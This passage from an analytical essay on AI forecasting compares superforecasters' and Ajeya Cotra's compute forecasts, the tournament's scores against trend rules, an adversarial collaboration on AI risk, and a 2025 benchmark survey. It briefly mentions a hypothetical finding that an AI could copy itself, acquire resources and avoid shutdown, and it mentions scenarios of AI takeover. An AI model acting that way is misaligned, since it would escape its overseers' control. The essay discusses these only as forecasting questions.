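| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
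| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The two sides disagreed most about spending. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was consistent with the trend in OpenAI's *AI and compute* and with the money available to companies like Google. She based her estimates for later years on what a company might pay if it believed TAI was within reach. Such companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values close to $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half of that. By 2040 one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single project. The final training run would account for a tenth to a half of the total, so she settled on $100 billion.

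That implies a doubling time of about two years from 2025 to 2040. Growth then slows until the largest run costs 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy, a ceiling based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. After that, spending grows with the economy, at 3 percent a year. Hadshar's comparison simplifies this to a single doubling time of 2.5 years, which Cotra confirmed was reasonable.

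Many of the superforecasters started from the current cost and applied a modest multiplier.

### Compounding to 2050

If the superforecasters' rates held constant from 2024 to 2050, spending would grow 8.5-fold (3.1 doublings) and FLOP per dollar would grow 81-fold (6.3 doublings), so training compute would grow about 690-fold. At Cotra's rates, spending and FLOP per dollar would each grow about 1,350-fold (10.4 doublings), so training compute would grow 1.8 million-fold.

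Under the superforecasters' numbers, the largest training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. With a constant doubling time, Cotra's figure would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $1 trillion in 2050, but her model caps spending at 1 percent of US output. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, so with 3 percent annual growth the cap would be about $500 billion in 2050. If spending stopped at that cap, it would grow about 660-fold from 2024 and compute would grow about 890,000-fold, still roughly 1,300 times the growth in the superforecasters' forecast.

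Algorithmic efficiency narrows the gap, because the superforecasters were more optimistic about it than Cotra. With all three doubling times combined, effective compute would double about every 12 months at the superforecasters' rates and every 9 to 11 months at Cotra's. But the superforecasters' 1.6-year halving time for algorithms comes from one image-recognition test and covers only the years to 2030. Cotra's model also limits how far better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement. For the evolution anchor, the limit is about five orders of magnitude, and faster progress only reaches it sooner. This may explain why the model's output hardly changed when Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7.

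### How the dates moved

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of requirements and replaced her trends with the superforecasters' forecasts. The table gives the resulting probability that the compute for TAI is affordable.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guesses | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% |
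| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% |

Cotra's median date for TAI was 2050 when she published the model and 2040 after she updated her views in 2022. With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the model gives a median of about 2090. One of Hadshar's analyses gives 2080, but the model's probabilities of 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100 fit 2090 better. Of the inputs Hadshar replaced, the doubling time of spending made the largest difference, and the halving time of prices accounted for most of the rest.

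The aggressive version uses the superforecasters' 95th percentiles for spending and efficiency and their 5th percentile for price, while the conservative version does the opposite. Hadshar treats the two as equivalent to a 90 percent confidence interval for the median estimate, but the calculation has two large errors with opposite effects. First, if the three quantities were independent, the chance that all of them would be at least as extreme as in a given version would be only 1 in 8,000, which makes the range too wide. Second, the highest growth rate for spending comes from dividing the 95th percentile for 2050 by the 95th percentile for 2024, which cancels out much of the uncertainty. The resulting growth in spending ranges only from 6.4 to 11 percent a year, or from 5-fold to 15-fold over 26 years, which is narrower than almost anyone could justify for a forecast to 2050.

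The experts' inputs were closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, but their medians produced dates similar to the superforecasters'. The experts' most aggressive inputs gave a 51 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, the only XPT result higher than Cotra's own.

Epoch AI released the second model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It has the same structure as Cotra's but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's predictions of text improve as its training compute grows. Epoch AI extended these laws to the point where a reader could not tell the model's writing from a person's even over long passages, reasoning that such a model could do much of people's intellectual work. The Direct Approach's default inputs continue historical trends, and Epoch AI warned that the results were not its staff's overall view.

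Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, replaced the Direct Approach model's defaults for spending and algorithms with XPT forecasts. The XPT question about the price of a GFLOPS had no close equivalent in the model. The growth figures in the table are ranges. The dates are averages over five runs because the model draws new random numbers each time.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's defaults |
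|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.6–4.5× |
| Median year for TAI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |

Growth in spending again made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic efficiency. The starting cost hardly mattered. The superforecasters' efficiency forecast was more optimistic than Cotra's assumption but more pessimistic than Epoch AI's, so it made TAI arrive earlier in Cotra's model and later in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI used research from December 2022, after the tournament had closed, in which the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months.

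The difference between 2065 and 2090 comes mainly from the models, since the superforecasters supplied both sets of inputs. Hadshar notes that Cotra's results are very sensitive to the distribution of compute requirements for TAI, which no XPT question covered. If the requirement is low, even the slow growth that superforecasters predicted is consistent with TAI arriving very soon.

### Why the superforecasters expected so little growth

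Hadshar quotes the teams' written arguments for such low spending forecasts. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another noted that the largest training run in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if OpenAI's trend had continued, but that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That team also cited a calculation by the research group AI Impacts implying that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets.

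These forecasters were right that OpenAI's trend had broken, but they replaced a doubling time of a few months with one of more than eight years. A later analysis with more data had put the doubling time at about six months. A forecaster who found the 3.4-month trend absurd could still have expected costs to double every year or two.

Other arguments drew on the news of 2022. Technology companies were cutting costs, and one team thought easy money might be ending. Several participants had read DeepMind's research on Chinchilla, a language model that outperformed larger ones because it trained on more text. They concluded that a shortage of text would keep models small, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Later estimates imply that GPT-4 used more than thirty times as much compute as Chinchilla. Someone also suggested that researchers had been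 showing off with the recent spending, and that companies would soon realize this and spend less.

The teams considered reasons for faster growth, including competition between rich companies, a possible national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the extra money companies would invest once AI revenue grew. Some participants followed Cotra and predicted rapid growth up to the limits of company budgets, but they were in the minority, so their forecasts had little effect on the median.

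The teams stayed closer to the trend when forecasting algorithmic efficiency, which had improved more steadily. One team calculated that if efficiency continued to improve 44-fold every seven years, the total gain since AlexNet would be 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. In the median forecast, progress slowed somewhat, with the halving time rising from about 1.3 years to 1.6. This suggests that forecasters rely on a trend when they trust it and otherwise fall back on the present value, although three questions are too few to be sure.

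### Questions that did not match the models' inputs

Hadshar stresses that none of the XPT questions exactly matched the models' inputs. The price question specified a chip's retail price at launch. Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar assumed that large companies pay a half to a third as much as ordinary customers, and Hadshar thinks this explains most of the fivefold gap between the two starting values.

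The price question was also about general computing, so it left out improvements specific to AI. Cotra expected chip designers to move memory closer to the processors, because sending data around a chip accounted for 70 to 80 percent of its cost, and she estimated that this could make computing three times cheaper. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could make it cheaper by another factor of two. A superforecaster who agreed with Cotra about all of this would still have given a slower rate. There was a real disagreement about whether new technologies, such as computing with light, would bring prices down much further in the longer run.

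The efficiency question had the opposite bias. Researchers can work directly on improving performance on a single test like ImageNet, so Cotra expected faster progress there than on the methods needed for TAI. She had adjusted the same kind of data to allow for this, while Hadshar used the superforecasters' figure unadjusted in the main analysis.

The question about the cost of the largest training run did include secret runs, but the superforecasters didn't mention them in their arguments. Cotra thought the largest unreleased run was probably two to eight times the size of the largest public one. Hadshar couldn't tell whether the superforecasters disagreed, overlooked the point, or misread the rules.

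Some forecasts also started from old data. A few forecasters used prices so outdated that their predictions for the lowest price of computing in future years were higher than the price at the time. The efficiency data came from a table that OpenAI had last updated in May 2019, more than three years before the tournament. A trend analyst could have corrected both problems quickly.

### The superforecasters' own estimates

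When asked directly, superforecasters gave TAI a much lower probability than the models do with the superforecasters' own inputs. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants for the probability of TAI by 2070. The median of 78 superforecasters was 3.75 percent, compared with 35 percent from Cotra's model and 53 percent from the Direct Approach. The experts' median was 16 percent, compared with 65 percent from the Direct Approach.

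One explanation is that the superforecasters rejected the models. Their comments during the tournament suggest that most would not have accepted Cotra's distribution of compute requirements, and nobody had asked them to. A forecaster can expect a developer to be able to afford a certain amount of compute by 2070 and still doubt that it is enough.

The definition of TAI probably matters as much. The survey defined its arrival by a year in which world output is more than 15 percent above any previous year's, when normal growth is about 3 percent, whereas Cotra's model only estimates whether a developer can afford the training. A superforecaster who was sceptical of AI's economic effects could accept the model's 35 percent and still arrive at 3.75 percent, by giving AI about a one-in-nine chance of causing such growth by 2070 if the compute was affordable.

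Answers to other questions support this explanation. The survey defined human-level AI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or something equally transformative, and the median probability of this by 2070 was 13 percent. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, and a 75 percent chance by 2100. Cotra's model, run with their inputs, produced fairly close corresponding probabilities of 20 and 60 percent. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass a list of four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with judges actively trying to detect the AI, was 2060.

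Relying heavily on any of these numbers would be a mistake. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median probability of 15 percent growth was 3.75 percent by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100. Growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so for the medians to fall in this order, some respondents must have contradicted themselves. The experts were even less consistent, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. Unlike the tournament, the survey did not reward accuracy or involve discussion.

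### Costs and prices since 2022

The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was probably already too low when they made it. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, and Epoch AI later estimated its cost at between $40 million and $50 million. OpenAI had said nothing about it, so the superforecasters could not have known. They also underestimated AI benchmark scores for 2024 and 2025.

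By July 2025 the gap was much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost about $700 million at the superforecasters' price for 2024 and about $130 million at Cotra's price for 2025. The superforecasters' forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 4 to 20, although the later date explains about a factor of two. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 1.4 to 8. In 2022, when technology shares were falling, she had come to think $1 billion was less likely.

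Hadshar compared the superforecasters' and Cotra's hardware price forecasts with a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI. FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval for the end of 2024, and Cotra's forecast was certain to be closer to the actual figure.

The growth rates have been further off than the starting values. The last column uses Epoch AI's figures as of November 2026.

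| Doubling time | Superforecasters | Cotra | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training runs | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 6.6 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Training compute | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 5.2 months |

At the recent rate, costs grow as much in 21 months as the superforecasters expected them to grow in 26 years. Together, their forecasts for spending and price imply that the largest training run would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, barely more than GPT-4 used, and about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2050. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run will pass the 2050 figure in the autumn of 2027.

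The trend analysts, Cotra and Epoch AI, also expected slower growth than has occurred, but they were off by much less than the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an analysis that used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute. In the Direct Approach, Epoch AI assumed by default that spending would grow by at most 91 percent a year, while its current estimate is 3.5-fold growth, an increase of 250 percent.

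There is little sign yet of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These company totals include experiments and serving customers, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest training runs. The recent fall in hardware prices is a weaker guide to the future, because most of it came from one change of chip generation.

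A few years of rapid growth aren't enough to show whether a forecast for 2050 is right. If the cost of the largest training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach 1 percent of US output, now about $300 billion, by 2030 or 2031. If spending then followed Cotra's ceiling to about $500 billion in 2050, the average doubling time since 2025 would be between 2.1 and 2.6 years, close to her 2.5. But most of the growth would have come in the first six years, so her model would have given TAI too low a probability in the 2030s. The superforecasters' forecast of $300 million in 2050 would require costs to fall. On the recent trend, the largest runs of late 2026 cost at least $700 million, so the most expensive run in 2050 would have to cost less than half what it does now.

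## How tournament forecasts compared with simple trend extrapolation

The compute forecasts came from only three of the XPT's questions. By mid-2025, 38 questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI had known answers, and the organizers scored the participants against two mechanical rules that required no knowledge of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the results.

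### Two rules without judgment

A no-change rule forecasts that the present state will persist. If a quantity is 14 today, the rule predicts 14 for every later date, and if an event has never happened, it predicts that the event won't happen. A trend rule extends the quantity's recent change. If the quantity rose from 10 to 12 to 14 over the past two years, a straight line gives 18 two years from now. The institute says only that its version "simply extrapolated the current trend", but writing such a rule also requires choosing how many past years to use and what shape of curve to fit. With the same three figures, extending the growth rate instead of the straight line gives 19.6.

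On the whole, individual forecasters beat neither rule, even though the rules don't use any news. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts did have some skill, since both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

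Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. That is more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, so an organizer would have gained much more by combining everyone's forecasts than by choosing the best group. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. But with 38 questions, several on related subjects, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either the median or the trend rule.

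### Too low on AI, too high on climate technology

The AI results were the most lopsided. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

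| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Any forecaster will sometimes give a 9 percent chance to something that happens. Four such results look worse, but they aren't independent. All four came from advances in the same language models, so it may be fairer to count them as one large surprise.

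The experts did better, but perhaps not because they expected much faster progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 essay *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the organizers as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. Two groups can agree on the most likely score but assign different probabilities to higher ones. In a normal distribution, the chance of a score at least 1.3 standard deviations above the middle is about 10 percent. If the distribution were 50 percent wider, the chance of reaching that same score would be 19 percent. A moderate difference in confidence could therefore explain a good part of the experts' lead.

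Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million).

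Neither group can have been pessimistic about technology in general. But the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, so they were more wrong about AI and less wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. This may partly explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall. A forecaster who tends to expect slow change will look accurate or inaccurate depending on which technologies the organizer asks about.

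### What the trend rule's success means for AI

The rules did well partly because of which questions were chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, which continued to do so. In Sempere's example of a rare catastrophe, a rule that always predicts zero scores better than a well-calibrated forecaster until the catastrophe happens.

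The institute's summary compares the forecasters with the rules across all 38 questions but gives no separate comparison for AI. A rule can outperform the forecasters overall and still do badly on AI. For example, if its Brier score were 0.05 better than theirs on 34 questions and 0.30 worse on the four AI outcomes in the table, its average over all 38 would still be better by 0.013.

Something like that probably happened to the no-change rule. If forecasts of some improvement in benchmark scores were too low, forecasts of no improvement must have been even lower. No AI had won Olympiad gold by 2022, so under the rule the probability of a later win would have been zero.

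Simple trend extrapolation is harder to judge. Extrapolating the rising benchmark scores would at least have correctly predicted further gains. The Olympiad question had no trend to extrapolate, because winning a gold medal is a yes-or-no outcome and no AI had won one yet. This is Erdil's objection to extrapolating tasks that AI can't do. An analyst could have tracked a related measure, such as the difficulty of the problems that AI systems could solve, but would have needed judgment to choose that measure and decide what score amounts to a gold medal.

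Training costs show how much an extrapolation depends on the trend chosen. If costs had doubled every year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, they would have reached about $150 million by the release of Grok 4 five years later, which is within the range of $130 million to $700 million implied by the price estimates for that model. Doubling every six months would have given $4.7 billion, and OpenAI's old 3.4-month doubling time would have given more than $900 billion. Both of these figures are too high, whereas the superforecasters' estimates were too low.

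The XPT result is therefore a good reason for a panel to start from the trend when a quantity has a long, steady record. It is much weaker evidence that a mechanical rule would have beaten forecasters on AI. To test that, someone would have to fix the rule in advance, apply it to dozens of AI questions, and score it against people who had seen the same data.

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would indicate whose extinction forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

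### Why months of discussion did not bring agreement

The tournament was meant to bring participants' views closer together as well as collect their forecasts. The superforecasters had good records and the experts knew the subjects, so four months of argument should have reduced their disagreements. But they still disagreed at the end about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 0.4 percent, compared with 3 percent for the experts.

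Karger and colleagues write in their paper on the tournament that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners who sifted methodically through the evidence. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when decades will pass before any result could embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how much long-run risk other participants would predict.

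The second finding suggests that these participants misjudged how widely others shared their views. The first is weaker evidence of bias. If someone thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people, they should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later.

In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, said the discussion was too thin. He counted 59 questions, and the organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to cover more. McCluskey would have preferred to ignore most of the questions and argue about the few points that would change someone's mind, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

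McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that the progress of 2022 was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI, and some pointed out that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the subject, and they began to think the problem might be solvable. He admits he was unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise.

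Other participants described similar problems in comments on Astral Codex Ten. One sceptic thought that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their arguments. Another participant said that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. A biology expert couldn't persuade superforecasters of the danger from engineered diseases, partly because the tournament restricted sharing hazardous information. On AI, the same expert "just went with what everyone else was predicting".

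People who comment may be unusually dissatisfied. But the biologist's remark is still a reason for caution about the experts' numbers, because an expert who copies the group adds no information to the aggregate forecast.

Ignorance of AI can't be the whole explanation. If the superforecasters had dismissed the danger mainly because they doubted that AI would become powerful, assuming that it would should have made them much more worried. When the organizers asked them in a survey after the tournament to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38 percent to 1 percent, still below the 3 percent that experts gave without that assumption. McCluskey himself guessed that disagreement about how powerful AI would become accounted for only about half of the dispute over whether it would have a big impact this century.

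The experts and superforecasters disagreed least where they had a historical record to extrapolate. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For natural pandemics, Astral Codex Ten put the historical rate at about 25 percent a century, or 20 percent by 2100. The experts said 8 percent and the superforecasters 4 percent, presumably allowing for better medicine. The large disagreements were about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophes, which have no such record. The benchmark forecasts for 2030 fit this pattern too, since people could agree on the trend in scores and still disagree about whether high scores meant that AI was becoming generally intelligent.

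### A second attempt with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 that addressed many of these complaints. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical of the risk. The other eleven were experts concerned about it, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants had eight weeks to work on this single subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

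The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The table gives the median forecasts for this and several related questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
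| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median forecast started 250 times higher than the sceptics' and finished 167 times higher. The discussion caused little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

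The organizers tested four explanations for the disagreement. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger said he thought the evidence counted against two of them: that people had not engaged properly with each other, and that they expected different things in the next few years. He was saddest about the evidence against the second, because if people had disagreed about the near term, events could have shown who was right.

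Participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their minds. For example, a concerned person who starts at 25 percent might give a reassuring event a 20 percent chance. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7 percent. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25 percent, as it must be if their beliefs are consistent. The best question would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5 percent.

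That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Because they thought it so unlikely, they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Jhrosenberg and colleagues note that a question likely to remove most of a disagreement will be hard to find, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

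Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes, though people often bring them up in these debates. This makes it less likely that better trend data will settle the argument about risk. Both groups were already confident that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Faster progress on benchmarks might lead them to expect this sooner without changing their views on what would happen next.

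Karger thought there was significant evidence for the other two explanations, different expectations about the distant future and different worldviews. The groups gave surprisingly similar estimates of the chance of severe harm over a thousand years. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. Some sceptics considered even a 1 percent risk high.

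The two groups' worldviews differed partly in their starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so rapid extinction seemed unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Analysts can't measure either starting point as a trend, and choosing between them takes much the same judgment that the two groups disagreed about.

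### Disputes about what the collaboration proved

Several participants and outside readers argued about these results in replies to the post. Alex Lawsen, a participant, questioned how well the groups had understood each other. The concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' summary of that position left this out. The omission weakens the organizers' claim that each side could summarize the other's arguments well, although it doesn't show that more discussion would have produced agreement. Karger responded to the general complaint by saying that people had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and that he saw no evidence that 1,000 would have been enough.

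David Mathers, a superforecaster from the original tournament, thought the failure to persuade the sceptics was evidence against the concerned side. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that supporters of such an argument should trust it less if it can't persuade careful people with good records. Lawsen replied that the sceptics had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolved within months. The organizers had also chosen them because they disagreed, so they were not a random sample of superforecasters.

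Lawsen is right about the selection, but the result still has some value. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts in the sceptical group, pointed out that the sceptics could have started low and then moved up a few points once they found flaws in their early thinking, yet they did not. He also suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will come, while a sceptic can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened. Similarly, trend analysts can simply extend a line, while forecasters who expect it to bend have to explain why.

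Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organizers' definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI taking control. In many of his scenarios, the economy grows enormously and some people survive, but humanity no longer decides its own future. Josh Rosenberg, who led the post, agreed that a better definition of a takeover would help, but noted that the gap remained very large when the organizers asked instead about the death of 60 percent of humanity. That result addresses the concern about literal extinction, but not Greenblatt's scenarios in which few people die.

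Averaging doesn't solve the problem for someone who needs a single forecast, because the result depends on the averaging method. With equal weights, the final medians of 20 percent and 0.12 percent give 10 percent in a linear pool and 1.7 percent in a log-odds pool. That sixfold difference is far larger than the change that eight weeks of discussion made to either group's forecast.

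## The AI Digest surveys of benchmark progress

Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores before the XPT. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, where the best system then scored 6.9 percent, the median forecast was 12.7 percent for 2022 and 52 percent for 2025. A Google model scored 50.3 percent in 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the Hypermind forecasts for the next year were better on MATH but far too low on MMLU, where the median was 72.5 percent a month before forecasting closed and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. By then Steinhardt was making his own forecasts, using the trend in scores and a list of improvements researchers might make. The two results fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

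Some of the errors may have come from the platform rather than the forecasters. One participant, replying to Steinhardt, recalled that Hypermind's website had limited how wide a distribution could be. It also displayed the current score, which probably pulled uninformed people's forecasts down. Another critic complained about poor pay. The width limit helps explain why some outcomes fell so far outside the predicted distributions, but not why the 2022 median for MATH was 38 points too low. The choice of platform seemed to matter, because the Metaculus crowd came close to both 2023 scores with a month's less information.

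### Who answered the survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran a similar exercise with researchers from the AI Futures Project when people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 people forecast between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 where AI would be at the end of 2025. The questions covered five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were, AI companies' revenue, and public concern about technology.

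The respondents were self-selected. The organizers advertised the survey on X, through a mailing list and among people they knew, and some well-known AI researchers shared their own answers. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to pass the survey on to "AI public intellectuals or discourse influencers". According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with both organizations, 73 percent of respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few respondents had strong forecasting records, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

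For each benchmark, respondents saw a description, the best AI score so far, and usually a measure of human performance. They saw few earlier scores, so they had little information about the trend, and most had to estimate the growth themselves.

### The benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
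| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, zero is the score of the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.)

These forecasts were much more accurate than assuming that scores would not change. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while repeating the starting scores would have missed by 40. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported much higher scores on two of the benchmarks: 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and about 24 percent on FrontierMath. Assuming no change from those scores would still have missed by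 30 points.

A trend rule would have been a stronger baseline, but its forecast depends on the shape of the curve. The best OSWorld score had risen from 12.2 percent in April 2024 to 24.5 percent when the survey opened. A straight line through those two points reaches about 46 percent at the end of 2025. A line through the log-odds of the scores, which keeps the forecast below 100 percent, reaches about 58 percent. That is close to the respondents' median of 60 percent and nearer to the outcome than the straight-line forecast, but two points are too few to put much trust in either trend.

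The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The combined median was 40 percent because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. The starting score of 24 percent was also misleading, because it came from OpenAI's own testing, while the organizers settled the question with Epoch AI's. In Epoch AI's tests, o3's best score was closer to 18.7 percent.

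Trend analysts could make the same mistake. In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst had predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50 percent by the end of the year, and had thought even 75 percent reasonable. Simulations of benchmark progress supported a high forecast, as did the mix of problems, three quarters of which were at undergraduate or graduate level. In retrospect, the analyst thought they had read too much into o3's sudden jump, and that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

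The forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate. Epoch AI found two common mistakes in the written reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Many said only that the benchmark looked hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring more scrutiny.

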